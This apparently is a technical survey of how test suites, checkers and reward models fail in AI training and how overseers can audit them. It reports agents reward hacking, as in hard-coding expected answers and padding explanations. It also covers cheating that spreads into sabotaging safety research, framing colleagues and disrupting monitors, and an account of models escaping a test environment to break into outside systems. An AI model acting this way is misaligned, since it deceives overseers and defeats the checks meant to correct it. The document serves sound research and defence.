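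Another approach is to count the tasks whose tests would accept a wrong patch if an agent looked for one. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tried this on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 checked software problems. An attacking model proposed up to three patches per task that were meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran them, then compared each passing patch with the real fix, both as text and by running the two on 6 to 12 inputs. The first version of the paper, from June 2026, counted 14 tasks (28.6%) as exploitable. The comparison with the real fix lowered this to 11 (22.4%), because the other three had passed only with the correct fix.

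The rate also depends heavily on the attacker:

| Attacker | Tasks that accept a patch with different behaviour | Different on an input the problem states |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the real fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the real fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown it | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the safer guide to wrong patches, since a patch that behaves differently on some unmentioned input may be a valid alternative. The sample is the dataset's first 50 tasks, minus one that didn't run properly, and covers only two of the 12 projects, so neither 22.4% nor 57.8% is a reliable estimate for the whole set. The rise between them is more informative, because the tests stayed the same and only the attacker improved.

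Exploitable tasks matter less if agents rarely exploit them, so Rajan checked 873 patches that had passed their tests and gone into the training data of an open coding agent. Of these, 19.4% gave a different answer from the real fix on a case that the problem describes. A model reviewed the evidence for each and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. When a second model also reviewed the evidence, the rate was between 6.4% and 10.5%, depending on whether both models had to agree. The rate was 5.4% in another public training set and 2.3% in a third. No person labelled any of these cases.

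The measured share of wrong patches can depend more on the standard of proof than on the patches themselves. On DeepSWE, a benchmark with hand-written checkers, Rajan confirmed only 12 of 1,344 passing patches from leading models as wrong, or 0.9%. An earlier audit, TestJack, had refuted 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark, though with different models and attempts. Rajan required a difference on a stated requirement and agreement between three model reviews, a rule that will miss some wrong patches. TestJack generated tests aimed at requirements a patch might violate and kept any test that the reference solution passed, so it can reject a correct patch that differs from the reference.

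### Tests that reject right programs

In one task from the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, the tests require a wrong answer. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a project in which the operator for "is not one of" behaved like "is one of". The developers later corrected it, but the benchmark uses a copy of the old tests, so an agent that implemented the operator correctly would fail.

Most false rejections are less obvious, and they are common. A test may depend on a function name or error message that the task never mentioned. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 training tasks and judged that 1,091 had tests that would reject a valid fix. Models made most of these judgements, and people checked a sample. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

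Tests that reject valid answers may also encourage cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents contest problems in a workspace where they could read and edit the tests. On 145 clear problems, Codex wrote the expected answers into its program once, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI never. On nine problems where the tests rejected some valid answers or broke the stated rules, they did so four, three and two times, respectively. On some of those nine, an honest program had almost no chance of passing. Nine problems is a very small sample, and the models date from 2025, but the difference is large enough to take seriously. It qualifies Ray's argument that false acceptance is the error more closely tied to reward hacking, because an agent that can't pass honestly has more reason to look for a false acceptance.

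### Whether people understand formal rules

If tests are unreliable, the overseer might hope to find mistakes by reading the specification. Engineers often recommend formal rules because people can supposedly read them. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers that made this claim for temporal logic and found that none had tested it on people other than the papers' authors.

One study tested whether people could check rules written in signal temporal logic, which adds measured quantities and time limits to the operators of linear temporal logic (LTL). After some practice, 62 people judged whether each rule was valid, meaning that it guaranteed a win for the blue team in a simple game of capture the flag. They could also answer that no plan could satisfy the rule, or that it allowed blue to lose. Their average accuracy was 45%. Half of the rules were valid, so answering "valid"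 every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants did lean towards answering "valid". They were usually right about good rules, but they also usually accepted rules that allowed a loss, which is the more dangerous mistake for an overseer. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Rewriting the formulas as indented English or as decision trees made no significant difference. Participants familiar with formal methods did slightly better but also tended to be overconfident. Most participants were not specialists, so the 45% is weak evidence of how well a trained engineer with plenty of time would do.

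Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested people who had studied LTL. They started the project after a speaker at a research talk made a mistake in an introduction to LTL and nobody else in the audience noticed. The table shows how often people made errors in each direction:

| Group | Writing a formula from English | Explaining a formula in English |
|---|---|---|
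| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, a year later | 47% | 24% |

The most common error in writing specifications was leaving out "always". In the shop, the formula "refund → delivered" needs G ("always") in front to ban refunds before delivery. Without it, the formula applies only to the first moment of the conversation, when no refund has happened yet, so every run would pass.

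The most common reading error concerned U (until). Half of the first group and 9 of the 11 later students forgot that "x until y" requires y to happen eventually. Someone making the same mistake would leave out the second half of the shop's confirmation rule.

People did better when they judged examples. Fakhoury and colleagues gave 15 programmers three tasks, each with five programs that a model might have written, only one of which was correct. Without help, the programmers identified the correct program 40% of the time. They succeeded 84% of the time when they first judged whether two tests were correct and TiCoder removed the programs that conflicted with their answers. When they had to supply the expected output themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement over having no help.

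Part of the gain came from having fewer programs to examine, because TiCoder left people with three or four instead of five. Confirming an answer was also easier than producing one. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. Everyone shown 0 as the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] agreed, but half of those who had to work it out wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues caution that people might also have approved a 3 if TiCoder had shown it, although people did reject both of the wrong tests in another task. Mistakes are serious in this method because a wrong answer removes every correct program from the list.

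### Known outputs, altered outputs and a second reader

These results suggest testing a specification on concrete cases, starting with outputs whose correct verdict the overseer already knows. Suppose the shop collects 20 conversations in which the agent did something wrong, and the checker accepts 3 of them. The measured false acceptance rate is 15%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 38%. The upper end is the rate at which 3 or fewer misses in 20 would have only a 2.5% chance:

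$$\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{20}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{20-k} = 0.025 \quad\text{gives}\quad p \approx 0.38$$

The lower end is the rate at which 3 or more misses would be equally unlikely. With 200 bad conversations and 30 misses, the range narrows to about 10% to 21%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 bad outputs with no misses.

Even these ranges assume that the collected cases resemble the outputs that training will produce, and they may not. In the rubric experiments, the judge made far more errors on the replies the policy learned to write than on its earlier ones. An acceptable error rate on known cases is therefore better treated as a minimum requirement, and a checker that meets it still needs to be tested against an attacker.

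The good outputs used to test a specification should include several different ways of doing the task. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed in their text from the developers' fix, sometimes because they changed another part of the code. A checker tested only on the developers' fix could reject all 45 without anyone noticing.

*SWEPatchTest* (2026) scores test suites on whether they accept correct patches and reject incorrect ones, using 82,579 patches for 619 tasks. Rajan reports its main result, that only 9.21% of test suites written by language models did both. But the benchmark labels a patch correct if it passes the official tests, so it penalizes a suite for catching an error those tests miss.

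When bad outputs are scarce, the overseer can make them by altering good ones. In the shop, one correct refund conversation gives at least four:

- The order is still in transit when the agent pays.
- The money goes to a stranger's account.
- The customer never confirms.
- The agent never pays the refund at all.

The five-line checker catches the first two and accepts the others. This takes a few minutes and reveals both of the checker's known gaps.

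The same method exposes faults in checkers that professionals carefully wrote by hand. *Veritas* (2026) tested the ones in DeepSWE by deleting one block of changes at a time from the correct solution. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete solution still received full marks. Deleting single lines raised the count to 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of those the missing line was only a comment or documentation. Someone therefore has to confirm that each alteration makes the output wrong.

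Rajan altered the outputs of correct solutions to scientific tasks, for example by adding noise, shuffling rows or replacing values with a constant. Five of 40 graders accepted altered outputs they should have rejected. One of the five checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table. Models attacking the graders had not broken any of these five, apparently because attackers look for shortcuts and don't try every kind of ordinary error.

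Judge models need a few extra tests. *Veritas* used 500 tasks to test a judge that compares answers with a list of facts. When the judge received the reference facts word for word, it accepted all of them on only 475 tasks. When it scored an identical answer twice, it changed its verdict on 72 tasks. Its prompt allowed numbers to be off by up to 5%, but on 100 tasks it rejected numbers that were 4% off. An overseer can run all three tests without collecting any new outputs.

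The tests can also have gaps. To measure these gaps, *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) planted seven kinds of fault in the scoring code of three sets of tasks. Its eight automatic checks detected all seven kinds in each set. Planting a few faults in a working checker is a good way to find out whether the overseer's own tests would detect them.

A second reader should be someone who didn't write the specification. People readily approve formal rules, so asking this reader whether the text looks right is probably not enough. It's better to give them the specification and a mixed set of cases, and ask which ones it would accept. The author sorts the same cases by what they actually want. Where the two disagree, either the specification is wrong or the reader has misunderstood it, and a judge model might misunderstand it in the same way.

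If running a program can check a claim, the overseer should run it. A language model can be the second reader for claims that can't be checked this way. In Rajan's study, there were 61 cases where a judge model said that a new test would block a particular wrong patch and execution could check the claim. The model was wrong in 30 of them.

### Searching for exploits and repairing them

A checker can still accept incorrect solutions after people have put a lot of work into it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) started with 731 tasks and repaired or removed 480 of them after several audits, in which models and engineers compared the instructions with the tests. Rajan reports that the repairs took engineers 404 hours. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then found a way to pass without a correct solution on 23 of 100 sampled tasks, with one attempt from the agent's normal view and one with the tests visible.

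Repairs can also break a working checker. When Rajan had a model write tests to block known exploits, 61.9% of the tests that ran properly failed on the real fix. Some had simple bugs, such as a wrong import, and one required the opposite of the function's documented behavior. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which strengthens tests using deliberately wrong patches, at first produced tests tied to details of the reference fix on 53 of 500 tasks. The audit of 2,265 training tasks filtered new tests more strictly, keeping a test only if it passed both the reference fix and every collected patch not labelled wrong.

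Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, combined attack and repair in an automatic loop. They first measured how often checkers could be exploited, using 1,860 command-line tasks for agents from five benchmarks. They told three leading models, which couldn't see the checkers' code, to pass each checker without doing the task. The models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. A judge model decided which successes were cheating, and the researchers found no mistakes when they checked 49 of the tasks by hand. Many tasks could be exploited in several unrelated ways, so fixing one flaw often left others.

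Their method starts by moving the checker to a separate sandbox, for the reasons given for isolating graders. It then repeats these steps:

1. **Attack.** A model reads the checker's code and tries to earn full marks without doing the task.
2. **Repair.** Another model studies the successful attack and changes the checker, the agent's environment or the list of files that pass between them.
3. **Validate.** The change takes effect only if it passes three safeguards for legitimate solutions.

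First, a review rejects any change that weakens a real check or alters the task's requirements. Next, the new checker must accept every stored legitimate solution. Finally, a model that has seen neither the checker nor a solution must be able to solve the task from the original instructions. In one case, a proposed repair accepted all 11 stored solutions but would have failed a new one because it left out a file that the new solution needed. The fresh attempt revealed the omission, and the repairing model restored the file.

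The loop used a small model, GPT-5.6-Luna, for most of this work, and stronger models then attacked the results. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 succeeded per attempt on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench:

| What Opus 5 was trying to do | Original checker | After moving the checker | After the full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the task honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Cheat with no help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
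| Cheat with hints from published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Cheat while able to read the checker | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Moving the checker accounted for most of the improvement against published exploits, but it did almost nothing to stop an attacker that could read the code. It took repeated repairs to lower that attacker's success rate. Collecting up to 15 attacks in advance and repairing once, with validation, left the rate at 83.3%, because the attacker never got to test the repaired version.

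The safeguards made the checker slightly less secure but prevented a large drop in the success rate of honest attempts. Removing them lowered the success rate of attacks by a model that could read the checker from 63.1% to 57.5%, but honest attempts then succeeded only 71.2% of the time. Fewer attacks succeeded partly because the checker was harder for anyone to satisfy. An overseer who measures only successful attacks would choose the worse version, the one without safeguards.

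The remaining rates are high for a checker that will face thousands of attempts. A single attempt succeeded 12.1% of the time, and at least one of three attempts succeeded on 17.6% of the tasks. Results on two other benchmarks were similar for an attacker that could read the checker. Opus 5 succeeded 81.1% and 74.2% of the time on them after the loop. Rajan's comparison of attackers suggests that a stronger model would succeed more often.

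The row of the table that applies to training depends on what the policy can learn about the checker. If the checker's code is hidden, the rate starts closer to 12% than to 63%, but the policy can still learn from its scores what the checker accepts. The overseer should therefore repeat the attack during training, using the latest version of the policy as one of the attackers.

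## What training does to a faulty specification and to a faulty rating

Even a well-tested checker accepts some wrong answers, and training can cause a few of them to make up most of a policy's output. Ratings have a similar weakness, because a policy can exploit mistakes made by the reward model and by the raters.

### How a 2% error grows

Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones, and the policy solves 5% of its tasks. Out of 1,000 attempts, the checker rewards all 50 right ones and 19 of the 950 wrong ones, so 28% of the rewarded attempts are wrong. If the policy solved half its tasks, the same checker would reward 500 right attempts and 10 wrong ones, and only 2% of the rewarded attempts would be wrong. As with tests of software patches, the problem is worst when most attempts are wrong.

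Whether those 19 attempts do much harm depends on what they have in common. If the checker errs at random, a wrong answer earns 0.02 on average and a right one earns 1, so training still favours right answers. Gupta and Joshi give the general rule. With a false acceptance rate of ρ⁺ and a false rejection rate of ρ⁻, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

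In theory, if J is above zero, random errors slow learning but do no other harm. At zero the policy learns nothing, and below zero it learns to be wrong. Here J is 0.98, so random errors would hardly matter.

The result is different if all 19 attempts use the same trick, such as printing the expected answer. Each attempt then gets the same reward as a correct answer, and the policy can use the trick on tasks it cannot solve. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments in which researchers planted faults of this kind. When the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", the policy solved only 0.6% of problems by the end, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When the checker wrongly accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", progress stalled at 64.3%. The policy didn't learn to exploit a fault that worked only half the time.

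### When reward rises and correctness falls

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this process mathematically. Let *p* be the share of answers the checker accepts and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a right answer, the share of right answers is *p*(1 − *q*). For example, if *p* rises from 60% to 80% while *q* rises from 10% to 40%, the reward looks much better, but the share of right answers falls from 54% to 48%.

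Correctness falls whenever

$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}$$

where the dots mean rates of change. The left side is what the policy loses as its accepted answers shift towards wrong ones, and the right side is what it gains from more acceptances.

*q* can rise for two reasons. First, wrong accepted answers contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common. Second, learning from right answers can also make the trick easier, an effect Moya and colleagues call leakage. For instance, a policy might learn from right answers to end with a neatly formatted result, when a neat result is all the trick needs. Leakage can also work in the opposite direction and favour right answers.

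In a simple simulation, the results depended heavily on the starting value of *q*. At 10%, correctness and reward both improved. At 30%, correctness improved and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. The 28% in the first example is uncomfortably close to the 30% case, though the simulation is too artificial to give a threshold for real training.

Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone can't reveal the problem. A complete record of a run, with every prompt, answer, reward and update, would look identical if some of the accepted answers were wrong instead of right, because the checker's verdicts would be the same. No monitor that uses only this record can distinguish the two cases, and no penalty for drifting from the starting model can guarantee fewer wrong answers without also losing right ones.

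The proof assumes that the monitor knows nothing about correctness beyond the checker's verdicts. A person who reads an answer and notices that it is wrong does know more, and the proposed correction depends on this kind of information. Auditors label some of the accepted answers as right or wrong, and training then lowers the probability of the wrong ones. A simple penalty could also suppress right answers that resemble them, so the method adjusts the update:

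$$\dot{\theta} = g - \lambda\, P_{\perp} \nabla p_H$$

Here θ denotes the policy's parameters, *g* is the ordinary update, *p<sub>H</sub>* is the probability of the wrong answers that auditors found, and λ is the strength of the correction. P<sub>⊥</sub> removes the part of the correction that would change how fast acceptances rise. The total share of accepted answers then grows as before, so any probability that wrong answers lose goes to right ones.

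The researchers tried this on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Training with audits of every accepted answer raised correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

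This is a favourable test, because the audit labels were perfect and the shortcut was simple. The researchers had also taught the model to take the shortcut before the main training. Having people audit a quarter of accepted answers would be expensive, since a run with 100,000 accepted answers would need 25,000 audits.

### Seven faulty checkers and an exact measure

Most experiments can't measure the intended goal on every output, so they estimate it from a separate test. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where a program can calculate it exactly. The task uses access rules like the shop's refund rule in Cedar. The rules allow or block an AI agent's request based on ten facts, such as the tool, the user's role and whether the message contains personal data. These facts can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a program to work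 out every decision.

The model receives a case, the rules and the decision, and has to explain the decision in two to four sentences. For each case, the program finds every smallest set of facts that settles the decision whatever the other facts are. A perfect explanation cites such a set and nothing irrelevant. Suppose three facts matter and an explanation cites those three and five others. Its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, so its true score is

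$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.375 \times 1}{0.375 + 1} \approx 0.55$$

The researchers then made seven faulty versions of this measure and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each. They also audited the faulty checkers using explanations built from templates, so the audit needed no trained model. The audit's main result is the selection error, the chance that a checker scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. A checker that guesses has a selection error of 0.5. The audit also shows whether a checker's scores are too high or too low on average.

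The model's true score was 0.731 before this training. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs with different random seeds.

| What the checker does | Selection error | Average error in score | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures the goal exactly | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Asks whether the cited facts settle the decision | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
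| Counts relevant facts and ignores irrelevant ones | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Checks only that the decision is stated correctly | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Misreads whether each fact is cited 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Treats some similar facts as the same | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses rules with one rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Has a judge model identify the cited facts | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

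**Padding.** An explanation that cites every fact always settles the decision, so the checker in the second row can't penalise irrelevant facts. In the first run, this checker's score reached 0.940 on new cases while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Facts cited per explanation rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. But the explanations became shorter, so a monitor that tracked only length would have missed the padding. Rubrics that mostly list what a reply should contain also encourage padding.

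The model soon stopped learning from the checker that looked only at the decision. Almost every explanation stated the decision correctly, so all eight in a group usually scored 1. Subtracting the group's average then left 0 for each, and 137 of the 150 training steps changed nothing. This checker's selection error is close to that of guessing because good and bad explanations usually tie.

In one set of rules, deleting a single rule changed 10.1% of all decisions, or about 12,600 cases. Yet training with one rule missing did no measurable harm, apparently because the checker still usually ranked the better explanation higher. This only partly reassures an overseer, because the model was told each decision and only had to explain it. An agent that makes the decisions itself, such as the shop's refund agent, could learn from an incomplete checker to approve the payments that the missing rule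 forbids.

Arunkumar and colleagues found that the loss in true score was roughly proportional to the selection error times the share of steps that taught something. The multiplier was 1.81 for checkers that scored too high and 0.77 for those that scored too low. In the first padding run, the selection error was 0.209 and 54.7% of steps taught something, so the formula gives 0.209 × 0.547 × 1.81 = 0.207, close to the actual loss of 0.204. This match doesn't count as a successful prediction, because the researchers fitted the formula to these same runs and did this version of the audit after the runs had finished.

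The replications are a better test. Across eight other set-ups, including a different model, the checker that encouraged padding lowered the true score in all ten runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven. But the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs, and none of the explanations tested accounted for the difference. An overseer could use selection error to decide which checker to repair first, but not to estimate how much damage each will do.

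The study is also narrow. It covers one kind of task, no model had more than 4 billion parameters, and several checkers had only one run in the original experiment. The researchers also tried training on 14 real, public sets of rules, but these were too easy for the models to learn much from them.

### Why studies of noisy checkers disagree

Some studies conclude that an imperfect checker is good enough for training, while others find that noisy data does serious harm. Gupta and Joshi argue that most of these conflicts come from comparing different kinds of error. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark even though the rewards were reversed at random on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. Another study used the model's own wrong answers as reference answers, and accuracy fell steadily as their share grew. Mathematical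 corrections that help with random errors failed in that study.

Even random errors can do serious harm. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although J was 0.4 and in theory this should only slow learning. In another experiment, reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered performance by three to five percentage points, while reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered it by less than two.

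However, a policy doesn't exploit every fault it could. Weak tests on a set of short Python problems inflated the training reward by about eight points but didn't change accuracy on other problems. The amount of wrong code that passed did not grow over 800 steps. Training reinforces a trick only if the policy happens to find it often enough, and weaker models sometimes never do.

Researchers still disagree about which error overseers should try hardest to avoid. Some advise reducing false acceptances even if the checker then rejects more correct answers, and others advise maximising J. In one code experiment with J fixed at 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors. This modestly supports Ray's view that false acceptance is the more dangerous error.

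Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, which contain no information, raised its score on one benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families improved little or got worse. Researchers haven't settled whether the Qwen model had seen the benchmark before or training strengthened habits that already worked. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. A rising benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that a checker works, at least until the overseer has tried another model family and problems written after the model's training data was collected.

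### Whether ratings fare better

In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far a policy can optimise a reward model before the results get worse. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and trained other reward models on its preferences. When they optimised a policy against those models, the gold model's scores for the policy's outputs rose at first, then stalled or fell. Later work found the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO.

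Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more preference data helps. They measure optimisation by *K*, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which describes how far a policy has moved from its starting point. Picking the best of *N* replies, for example, gives

$$K = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

so picking the best of 8,192 gives a *K* of about 8. In a simplified model, they prove that the possible gain in true reward is at most roughly

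$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(pM)\}}$$

σ measures how much the replies vary in quality, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds ln(*pM*), further optimisation can't raise this limit and risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

Because of the logarithm, adding labels helps only slowly. If *p* is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, or 500 times as many, raises the limit by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues found a similar pattern when a 70-billion-parameter reward model, instead of people, supplied the preferences and much smaller reward models learned from them. The square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in the smallest models' best results, though a plain logarithm explained almost as much, 99.0%. The researchers chose among existing replies or reweighted them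 instead of training a policy, so the rule may not carry over exactly to ordinary training.

A reward model can also predict ratings accurately and still reward the wrong thing, because raters make mistakes. The standard example is sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. Suppose people choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal replies 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, flattery then earns a bonus of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. A quality that people prefer 73% of the time earns a much larger bonus, about 1, but a policy can add flattery to almost any reply more easily than it can become right more often.

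The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) links overoptimised reward models to sycophancy and long-windedness. It notes that length can remain a target unless the reward model separates it from content quality. A written rule may not prevent sycophancy, as the flattering version of GPT-4o showed.

None of these experiments trains policies on a faulty checker and on faulty ratings for the same goal, so they can't show which does more damage. They do suggest differences in how an overseer finds and repairs the faults:

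- **A fault in code** gives the same result every time, so an overseer can reproduce it, correct it and rescore every stored output almost for free. Unfortunately, a policy can rely on a trick that works every time.
- **A reward model's mistake** has no line of code to correct. New ratings of the policy's latest outputs can reveal it, and the overseer then has to retrain the model and check whether other scores have changed.
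- **A mistake that raters share** will also appear in new ratings from the same people. Finding it takes another kind of evidence, such as questions with known answers or raters with more time and expertise.

Judge models are about as hard to repair as reward models. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that approved certain meaningless or empty replies. Training it on known examples of such replies reduced its false acceptances from an average of 655 per run to 42 and prevented the earlier collapses. But a new search found other strings that fooled the repaired judges between 9% and 31% of the time.

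### Whether learned cheating spreads

Learning to exploit a faulty checker can also make a model misbehave outside the task being checked. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* reported that models that had learned to cheat on Anthropic's coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious people, among other misbehavior. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, apparently prevented most of this broader misbehavior, although the models still cheated on the tasks.

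Attempts to reproduce the result on open models have had mixed success. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four models at the UK AI Security Institute. When the prompt described possible cheats but asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most settings. Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In the worst of these runs, the models misbehaved in 4% to 6% of tests on average, mostly in fictional scenarios where they could frame a colleague or disrupt a monitoring system. Some models that had also trained on documents about cheating framed the colleague in up to 71% of cases. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, misbehaved only slightly more than before, and in one setting it misbehaved less.

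*Shallow Beliefs* by Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer spread from cheating to broader misalignment. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on a range of other evaluations, while models trained on a version without loopholes did not. Inoculation prompting kept misalignment close to the level of models that never cheated, although Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from it on their models.

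Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the spread by first training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as a useful way to find faults. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, even when challenged, but after learning to cheat it became more misaligned than models without that training. Models trained on the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure, where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that weren't. This suggests that judging such training by what a model says can be misleading. The result doesn't directly contradict *Teaching Claude Why*, which didn't test this kind of training.

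EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used a collection of 26 kinds of exploit to test whether a model that learns some exploits will also use others. After fine-tuning on some of them, GPT-OSS models used unfamiliar ones more often, whether or not they were asked to cheat. Qwen models did so only when asked.

Cheating can also pass from one model to another. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, six models first learned from another model's solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Removing the cheating solutions from the data prevented this.

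These experiments all concern programs and tests, so they don't show whether a policy that learns to flatter raters would misbehave more widely. Their results still make it unsafe to assume that a model that cheats on one kind of task will behave well on others, although the size of the effect depends on the model and the training.

Faulty rewards also contributed to a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI acknowledged in its August report that training had sometimes rewarded the models for reaching answers by unintended methods, and that this behaviour had become more common during training. OpenAI discovered much of this only when it reviewed old training runs after the incident.

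### What to monitor

The most direct check is to sample accepted outputs throughout training and use human reviewers or a trusted test to determine which are right. In the earlier example, acceptance rose from 60% to 80% while correctness fell from 54% to 48%. Suppose an overseer audits 100 of the later accepted answers and finds 40 wrong. The share of all answers that are right is then probably between 40% and 56%, a range that still includes the original 54%. With 400 audits and 160 wrong answers, the range narrows to 44% to 52%, which is below 54% and so shows the decline. A smaller sample of rejected outputs would show whether the checker has started to reject good work.

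Held-out checks should differ from the training checker in more than their examples, because a second test suite by the same author may have the same gaps, as a second rubric can. For example, if the training checker requires every refund issued to be safe, the held-out check could test whether customers who are entitled to a refund receive one. If the shop's agent learns to refuse everybody, its training reward stays perfect but its held-out score falls to zero.

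People who rate sampled outputs shouldn't know an output's reward or which checkpoint produced it. If they compare outputs from the latest policy and an early one without seeing the rubric, they can notice a decline in qualities the rubric leaves out. The sample should also include some questions where the user confidently states a wrong answer and the overseer knows the right one, because these can reveal sycophancy.

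The overseer should then plot these results next to the training reward. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, shows how early reward and accuracy can diverge. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of the run, on a larger set of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. At step 45 the policy had barely moved from its starting point, with a *K* of about 0.007, so a limit on drift would probably not have caught the problem.

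*Better Call Reward* also tracks the correlation between the training reward and the true result over recent outputs. The correlation stayed near zero, so a higher reward was almost no evidence that an answer was correct. An overseer can calculate the same correlation from audited outputs. A constant gap between the reward and the true result may be harmless, as with the checker with a missing rule, but a correlation that falls towards zero means the reward is no longer useful for ranking outputs.

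A single average can hide a problem even when the measure behind it is sound. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their padding model on five real sets of rules it hadn't seen, and it got the highest overall score of any version, 0.779. It cited nearly every fact, which raised its recall to 0.965 and more than made up for its low precision. The overseer should therefore plot separate measures, especially of anything the checker ignores. The share of groups in which every output gets the same reward is also worth recording, since it takes no extra work and shows when the checker's rewards no longer give the model a training signal.

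Reading the model's written reasoning can help, but it doesn't replace checking the output. Golechha and colleagues saw models work through a problem honestly in their reasoning and then cheat in the answer. This happened more often when training strongly penalised drift from the starting model.

These checks should stay out of the reward, because a policy trained on a held-out test can learn to exploit that test too. Repeatedly using the test to choose between checkpoints has a similar but weaker effect, so the overseer should keep some cases unused until the end. When the gap widens, the overseer can stop the run, return to a checkpoint from before the decline, and read the highest-scoring outputs that the auditors marked as wrong.
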